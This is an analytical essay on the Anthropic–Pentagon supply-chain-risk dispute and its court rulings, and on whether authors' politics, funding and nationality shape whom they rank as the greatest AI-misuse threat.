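These orders mostly helped AI companies, but the administration's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen to a company that refuses a government request. The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

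American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn officials asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

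The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was over who decides how Claude may be used. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either name it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

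Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and threatened the company with criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Agencies began blocking Claude the same day. Anthropic's formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed within a week.

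The US government has named Anthropic, an American AI company, as a threat, for a reason that resembles the case against company leaders in Forethought's report. Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives", should control the armed forces. Anthropic's supporters see the government as the threat, because they believe the president and Hegseth are punishing the company for refusing to remove limits on the tools that a repressive government would want.

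The evidence for Hegseth's accusation is thin. Lin found that Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, can't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it, and could enforce its terms only through the contract. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had offered to make exceptions if officials phoned for permission, which would have given the company some say over operations. He also complained that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports linked the complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to that use of Claude.

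### Two courts and two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law Hegseth relied on covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit that description. She also doubted that officials believed their own warning. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, and in April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

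The Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, passed in 2018, which Anthropic had to challenge separately in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. They accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". They concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

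The two courts differed over how a company controls its AI. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't access or change a model after delivery. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. Forethought worries about company leaders for the same reason, since a hidden loyalty would enter a model during training. But every AI developer trains its models, and the government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody can inspect. The appeals court's reasoning could therefore apply to any supplier that sets limits.

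Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects to the uncertainty for other contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who sides with the government, accepts that judges should review such decisions. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He has a point about procurement, because an army can reasonably refuse a tool that comes with conditions. His argument is harder to apply to a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

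Anthropic drew briefs from an unusual mix of supporters, including 149 former judges, former service secretaries, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For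 now, only the designation under the 2018 law stands, because Lin set the other one aside.

The dispute provides more evidence about checks on the executive than about its intent. Courts did constrain the executive, but Lin ruled six months after Trump's order, and agencies had dropped Claude within days. Competition was also a weak check on the government. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. This gives some support to Davidson's prediction that a president could demand loyal AI however many companies there were. Lin's finding of retaliation is evidence that the administration was willing to punish a critic, but not that anyone planned to use AI to stay in power. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim in the case before it.

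### Texts from before and after

Events like these could have moved rankings towards American actors. Testing that requires threat comparisons by the same author or organisation from both before and after January 2025, and few exist.

The AI Now Institute comes closest. According to AIhub's *2023 landscape* (2023), the institute's April 2023 report, *Confronting Tech Power*, dealt with the concentration of power in the technology industry and proposed policy reforms and other ways to confront it. In June 2025 Brennan and colleagues named Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and presented their argument as a continuation of the earlier one. But their opening now addressed readers who oppose "tech oligarchy, and rising authoritarianism" as well as corporate consolidation, so it put rich individuals and repressive governments beside the companies.

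American politics may well explain that new language, but only the repeal of Biden's order, DOGE and the administration's other early moves came soon enough to influence it. The July plan, the December order and the dispute with Anthropic all came later. The industry had also grown enormously since 2023, and that alone could make one of its critics sound more alarmed. Brennan and colleagues blame both Biden's administration and Trump's for helping the companies, so a change of president can't be their main reason for worrying about the state. Companies were at the top in both reports. After the Action Plan appeared, two of the institute's directors went on the podcast Equity to discuss whom it benefits, and the episode's notes again focus on AI companies and the government support they receive.

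80,000 Hours has an earlier and a later page on the subject, but both date from 2025, so the earlier one isn't a true baseline. The earlier page, an article on power grabs, follows Forethought's coup report and describes three routes: AI developers seize control, someone uses military AI for a coup, or political leaders entrench themselves. The later profile, which covers more than power grabs, has no separate entry for political leaders and refers more generally to companies and governments.

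None of that is a move towards the US government. The later profile's main text mentions none of the executive actions described here, although the repeal, DOGE and the Action Plan had all happened by September 2025, the latest date in the profile. 80,000 Hours even lists the institutions of "places like the US" among the reasons power might stay widely spread. The change probably reflects Hadshar's disagreement with Davidson over how central power grabs are.

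Amodei's position changed the most. In October 2024 he presented democracies as the remedy, but in January 2026 he ranked them as the second-greatest threat and added AI companies to the list. The timing is consistent with American events having influenced him, because he was already exchanging emails with Michael about surveillance and autonomous weapons in December 2025. Pentagon officials later included the January essay in their record for the designation. Amodei writes only that safeguards are eroding in some democracies and doesn't name the United States, but he had a commercial reason not to name his largest government customer, so the omission doesn't rule out that influence. AI also improved a great deal in those 15 months, which could also explain the change.

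| Author or organisation | Earlier order | Later order | Could US actions explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Technology companies first (2023) | Companies still first, now beside oligarchs and authoritarian government (2025) | In part, though only the earliest actions |
| 80,000 Hours | AI developers, military plotters and political leaders (2025) | Companies and governments, with more on wealth and information (2025) | Probably not, since the main text cites none |
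| Amodei | Autocracies as the danger, democracies as the remedy (2024) | Chinese Communist Party first, democracies second, companies fourth (2026) | Possibly, though he names no eroding democracy |
| Mazarr | Rivalry between the US and China (2025) | Separate emergencies, few of them deliberate attacks by great powers (2026) | Probably not, since his reason is that AI will progress gradually |

The table includes Mazarr, the RAND political scientist, because his emphasis also changed in this period, but not towards presidents or companies. His case is a reason not to attribute every change since 2025 to Trump.

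Most sources that cite American conduct have no earlier ranking for comparison. Current Affairs ranks the United States above China partly because of its recent conduct towards Venezuela and Greenland, but the magazine's older examples would have supported the same ranking in 2024. Tech Policy Press' essay on Musk cites DOGE, but readers can't tell from it what its contributors would have said a year earlier. Concern about American actors also predates these events. In 2023, China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing its technological power, and Varoufakis and AI Now blamed technology companies. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner warned that American chief executives might overthrow their own government.

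### Authors who kept China first

Several authors saw the same events and didn't change their rankings. The most striking case is Anthropic. Its May 2026 policy paper still put the Chinese Communist Party first and left out abuse by democratic governments, even though the Pentagon had named the company a security risk two months earlier and the company was suing the administration. Anthropic knew about these events, but it may have left out such abuse because of the paper's subject.

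The National Institute for Public Policy also kept China first. It criticizes the Action Plan for neglecting Beijing's political goals, so its analysts fault the administration for too little concern about China, not for too much power at home.

For people who think the United States must win the AI race, the 2025 executive orders reduce the danger. Trump made this argument in the December order, saying that companies need freedom from state laws because the country is racing its adversaries. On this view, a safety rule that slows American companies by a few months is a risk because it helps whoever is in second place. The argument has some merit if the main threat is a foreign government gaining overwhelming power. But it doesn't address the threat from whoever controls American AI, and a large American lead would make that threat worse.

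The Anthropic designation is hard to defend on those grounds. It excluded one of the country's leading AI companies from military work while other parts of the government were preparing to use Mythos. A defender can reply that an army needs reliable suppliers during a war, even if their AI is slightly worse. The appeals court made a similar argument in April, when it declined to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict.

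Four comparisons can't settle whether rankings moved. They were chosen because suitable texts exist, not because they represent everyone who writes on the subject, and all four come from American or English-speaking organisations that already worried about concentrated power. Only Amodei clearly moved towards domestic actors, and AI Now did slightly. Even if all four had, that would happen by chance one time in 16 (0.5⁴) if each author were equally likely to move towards domestic actors or away from them.

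The Pew polls have a much larger sample, though on a different question. Democrats' and Republicans' answers moved in opposite directions after the White House changed hands. If people who write rankings behave the same way, some who now put the US government near the top will lower it again when a president they prefer takes office, even if the powers of the office stay the same.

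## Author affiliation, funding and nationality

An author's employer, funders and country could affect a ranking. Polls suggest a similar effect among Americans, whose trust in their government depends partly on which party runs it. The table compares the main texts. Where a text doesn't rank the actors, the last column gives the one that its analysis implies would rank first.

| Text | Employer and country of work | Funding and financial interests | Ranked first |
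|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups* | Forethought, Britain; earlier Open Philanthropy, US | Open Philanthropy and private donors | AI project leaders, heads of state and military officials, in no order |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Anthropic, US | His stake in Anthropic, which had a Pentagon agreement | Chinese Communist Party |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Formerly OpenAI, US | His AI investment fund | Chinese Communist Party |
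| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Center for AI Safety, Schmidt's own ventures and Scale AI, US | Drones (Schmidt) and military AI (Wang) | Any state close to superintelligence, with China as the main rival |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project, US | Charitable donations; Kokotajlo's shares from his time at OpenAI | AI with its own aims |
| Brennan and colleagues, *Artificial Power* | AI Now Institute, US | Foundations, no corporate donors | Large US technology firms |
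| Current Affairs | Magazine, US | Mostly its readers | United States |
| Cai Cuihong | Fudan University, China | Chinese state university | United States |
| China's Foreign Ministry | Chinese government | Chinese government | United States |
| Qing Yuan in *Qiushi* | Communist Party journal, China | Chinese Communist Party | AI that escapes human control |

Only three of the ten texts have an author who was running or starting an AI, defence or investment business, and they are also the only three that treat China as the main adversary. If three of the ten texts put China first at random, the chance of this match would be 1 in 120. But the pattern is fragile, partly because the texts were not chosen at random. It would also be weaker if owning shares counted, because Kokotajlo kept his OpenAI shares after he left and doesn't put China first. Adding two more texts weakens it too, because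 the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, puts China first, while Konwinski, a technology entrepreneur, worries most about the leading AI companies. With both included, the chance of an overlap of at least three texts rises to 33 in 495, or about 7%.

Konwinski's case also shows how easy it is to explain a ranking by its author's interests after the fact. He has businesses that benefit from open models, so blaming the closed labs suits him, just as blaming China suits Anthropic. Country of work predicts little among the Americans, who differ on whether to rank China, American companies, the United States or AI itself first.

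### Investors and defence businesses

*Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Aschenbrenner turned his essays into the investment thesis of a hedge fund. According to a report in The Information, quoted in *Caruso's Quick takes*, he disclosed the new firm on his personal website at about the time the essays came out. His financial interest therefore began at about the time he published the argument.

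Aschenbrenner's fund borrowed heavily to bet on memory chips and data centres and reached $45 billion, before a fall in chip stocks in July 2026 cut it to about $10 billion. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he had kept his stake in Anthropic and was about to marry Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reported that in November, after a third-quarter loss of 65%, he was still backing Anthropic and predicting "full-on superintelligence in 2028".

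These interests have more to do with Aschenbrenner's timelines than with his ranking. Someone who owns shares in data-centre companies gains if people think superintelligence is close and want to build it quickly, whichever country they fear. Fear of China does strengthen the case for building quickly in America. But Aschenbrenner also warned that AI chief executives might overthrow the government, and he wanted the state to take charge of their most important work, which their investors might not welcome. His losses suggest he believed his forecasts enough to bet on them, but they can't show whether he is right about the Chinese Communist Party.

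Schmidt led the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Gizmodo later relayed a report that he was building a start-up to sell attack drones to Ukraine. In July 2025 he signed an agreement with Ukraine as chief executive of the drone maker Swift Beat, which promised to deliver hundreds of thousands of drones that year, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). The company was to supply them at cost, so he may have expected little immediate profit.

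In March 2025, the month *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Wang's company, Scale AI, won the lead role in Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to speed up military planning with AI (DefenseScoop, 2025). The first tools were for commands responsible for deterring America's most powerful adversaries, including Indo-Pacific Command (Breaking Defense, 2025). In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Wang (O'Brien, 2025). Bloomberg (2025) put his own cash and equity in the deal at more than $5 billion. Wang took the Meta job after the paper came out, so it is weak evidence about why he wrote it, but Scale's military business is relevant.

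The overlap with business interests is clearest in the recommendations of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call for drone supply chains that don't depend on Chinese parts and for AI in military command and control, both of which are close to what Schmidt and Wang were selling. They also prefer light regulation to nationalising AI companies. Their deterrence proposal serves those interests less well, because it would expose American data centres to sabotage too.

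### A chief executive who lists companies as a threat

Anthropic's critics say its warnings serve its business. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses it of exaggerating dangers to win rules that would hold back open models and limit competition, and Trump's adviser David Sacks has accused it of fearmongering to influence regulators. Ranking the Chinese Communist Party first fits this suspicion, since the chip controls Amodei wants would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

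The suspicion is harder to reconcile with his decision to list AI companies at all. He also told an Indian podcaster that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few companies were gaining, "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Such an admission usually deserves extra weight because people seldom invent reasons to distrust themselves.

Including companies on his list carried little risk for him, though, because he ranked them last and a reputation for candour may attract staff and customers. Refusing the Pentagon's terms put a large contract at risk, so it is better evidence that he means what he writes about surveillance and autonomous weapons. His job alone can't explain why his view of democracies changed between 2024 and 2026, since he ran Anthropic throughout.

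When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal makes it unlikely that he writes for money, but it doesn't show whether his scenario is accurate.

### How funders select authors

According to a closing note in Forethought's coup report, Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while they worked at Open Philanthropy, and the report's views aren't the foundation's. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed about $7 billion since 2014, mostly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. This money supported a report that names AI company leaders as likely plotters, even though Facebook's parent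 company is itself trying to build frontier AI, which suggests that donors don't only fund research that protects their wealth.

Selection is a better explanation, because donors who already worry about advanced AI hire people who share the worry, and nobody has to tell those people what to conclude. Forethought sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), partly for more work on coups. Its head explains in *Forethought has room for more funding* that it mostly raises money from "highly-aligned private donors". Coefficient Giving recommends it to other donors, but Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, didn't consider it a good fit at the time. An organisation that had concluded that coups were a minor risk would have struggled to raise money for more research on them.

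Funders select critics of the industry in a similar way. The AI Now Institute says it has taken no corporate money since mid-2022 and doesn't let the foundations that support it influence its findings. The Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* records a grant of $367,500 to the institute in November 2025 for work on "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry". Ford approved the grant five months after *Artificial Power* came out, so the money couldn't have paid for that report. But in the grant's title, Ford already assumes that the industry's power is unaccountable.

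The profile *AI Now Institute* on InfluenceWatch, a conservative site, also lists the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations as funders. It gives the institute's founding year as 2007, but the institute says 2017, so the profile's other details need checking too.

Funding also affects how much research each danger gets, so the amount of research is not a reliable guide to which danger is greatest. Coefficient Giving gave the AI safety group Redwood Research about $36.6 million in a single grant, roughly 100 times as much as Ford gave AI Now. Redwood studies how to control AI systems, not who might misuse them.

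AI companies' shareholders may soon become much larger donors. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of that each year would provide $37 billion, though the amount depends on the companies' valuations and planned stock-market listings. Researchers who study coups by AI executives might then depend on funding from people whose wealth comes from those executives' companies, which would make direct conflicts of interest a more serious worry than they have been so far.

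### Shared information and local experience

Authors who agree may have learned from one another. The coup report thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, for their comments. Kokotajlo has since endorsed Forethought, saying he would probably want to work there if he weren't at the AI Futures Project. Joe Carlsmith, another reviewer, moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic and also praises Forethought in its *Research on how to navigate the transition*. None of this is improper, and expert reviewers probably improved the report. But these groups aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of texts suggests.

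An author's background can affect a ranking partly by providing relevant knowledge, even when the effect looks like national bias to outsiders. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that his mother grew up in East Germany, which may help explain why dictatorship alarms him so much. An Indian official who watched Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy saw a risk of depending on foreign technology that an American might never have had reason to consider.

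Political limits in China have a different effect, because a scholar there who thought the Communist Party was most likely to misuse AI couldn't safely say so in print. Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua University, published essays criticising Xi Jinping. In July 2020 police detained him for several days, and the university dismissed him. The absence of rankings in Chinese journals that put the party first is therefore no evidence of what Chinese scholars believe. Departures from the official line, such as Cai and Guan's warning about dependence on Chinese technology, are more informative.

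### Studies of funding and its effects

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched public information on 267 research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Huawei and OpenAI.

| Professors with known funding sources | Direct funding from the companies | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
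|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those with a recent paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure is less dramatic than it looks because it counts even a decades-old internship as a tie and leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose funding the study couldn't determine. If none of them had ties, the figure would be 65%. Direct funding differs by only six points between ethics researchers and computer scientists overall, which could easily be chance with 33 people. The four universities studied are also among the richest and best connected.

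Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties and didn't measure whether funded professors reached different conclusions. They say they can't prove any intent to influence academics, and that the evidence of the tobacco industry's motives came out through lawsuits. But they cite reporting that Schmidt took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund, and that he once cited a Google-funded paper to Congress without mentioning the funding.

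Research on tobacco includes a stronger test. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The people who rated the articles' quality didn't know who had written them or what the study was testing. Even this study didn't show whether industry money changed authors' minds or the industry found people who already agreed with it.

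Newer work still mostly counts ties to industry and government. In 2023 Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues examined 78,187 papers on language technology and found that industry's presence among authors had grown by 180% between 2017 and 2022. In *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, traced donations to the 50 leading American foreign-policy think tanks. They found that large defence companies had given at least $34.7 million over five years, and that RAND alone had received about $1.4 billion from the US government. RAND's researchers have nevertheless been among the sharpest critics of an all-out race with China. Nobody seems to have tested whether funding changes whom authors rank as most likely to misuse AI.

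### Why an interest doesn't refute a claim

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI companies are a serious threat. If a chief executive would say they are 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, hearing that warning should raise the reader's estimate to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. If a campaigner would give the warning 95% of the time if it were true and 70% if it were false, the estimate should rise only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.7) ≈ 58%. If a spokesman has to give the warning either way, the estimate should stay at 50%. These numbers are invented to illustrate that a speaker's interest can make a warning worthless as evidence without making the threat less likely.

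Motives also matter less when readers can check the evidence. China's Foreign Ministry has every reason to complain about export controls, but readers can confirm that the controls exist. They can also check Amazon's share of the cloud market, whoever funds AI Now. Readers depend more on an author's honesty when a claim concerns somebody's intentions or an unreleased model, or when they can't tell what the author left out. For example, the evidence about Chinese chips in Anthropic's *2028* could be entirely accurate, but the paper leaves out abuse by American companies, which makes the overall picture more favourable to Anthropic.

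### What a fair test would need

Researchers would have to choose the sample by a rule that doesn't depend on the texts' conclusions, such as including every text in English or Chinese from 2023 to 2026 that matches certain search terms and compares at least two possible misusers. Including only famous texts would bias the sample towards authors with money, connections or alarming claims. Researchers should publish the rule and their planned analysis before they read the texts.

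Two people would then separately record each text's ranking, using copies without names, employers or other clues to the author. Removing these clues would be difficult, because Amodei refers to his job in his argument. Another team would record each author's funding and investments at publication, so that Wang's move to Meta wouldn't affect how a paper he had already written was classified. If 30% of authors without a commercial interest ranked China first and 50% of those with one did, a study would need roughly 90 texts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

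Even then, authors with commercial interests might know more about AI, or work mostly in the United States. Comparing authors within one country would help account for location. To account for knowledge, researchers could follow people who, like Carlsmith, changed employers, and compare what they wrote before and after the move with the work of similar colleagues who stayed. If their rankings shifted before the move, selection would be the more likely explanation. A later shift could come from the new employer's influence or from information the author gained there, and interviews might help to tell which.
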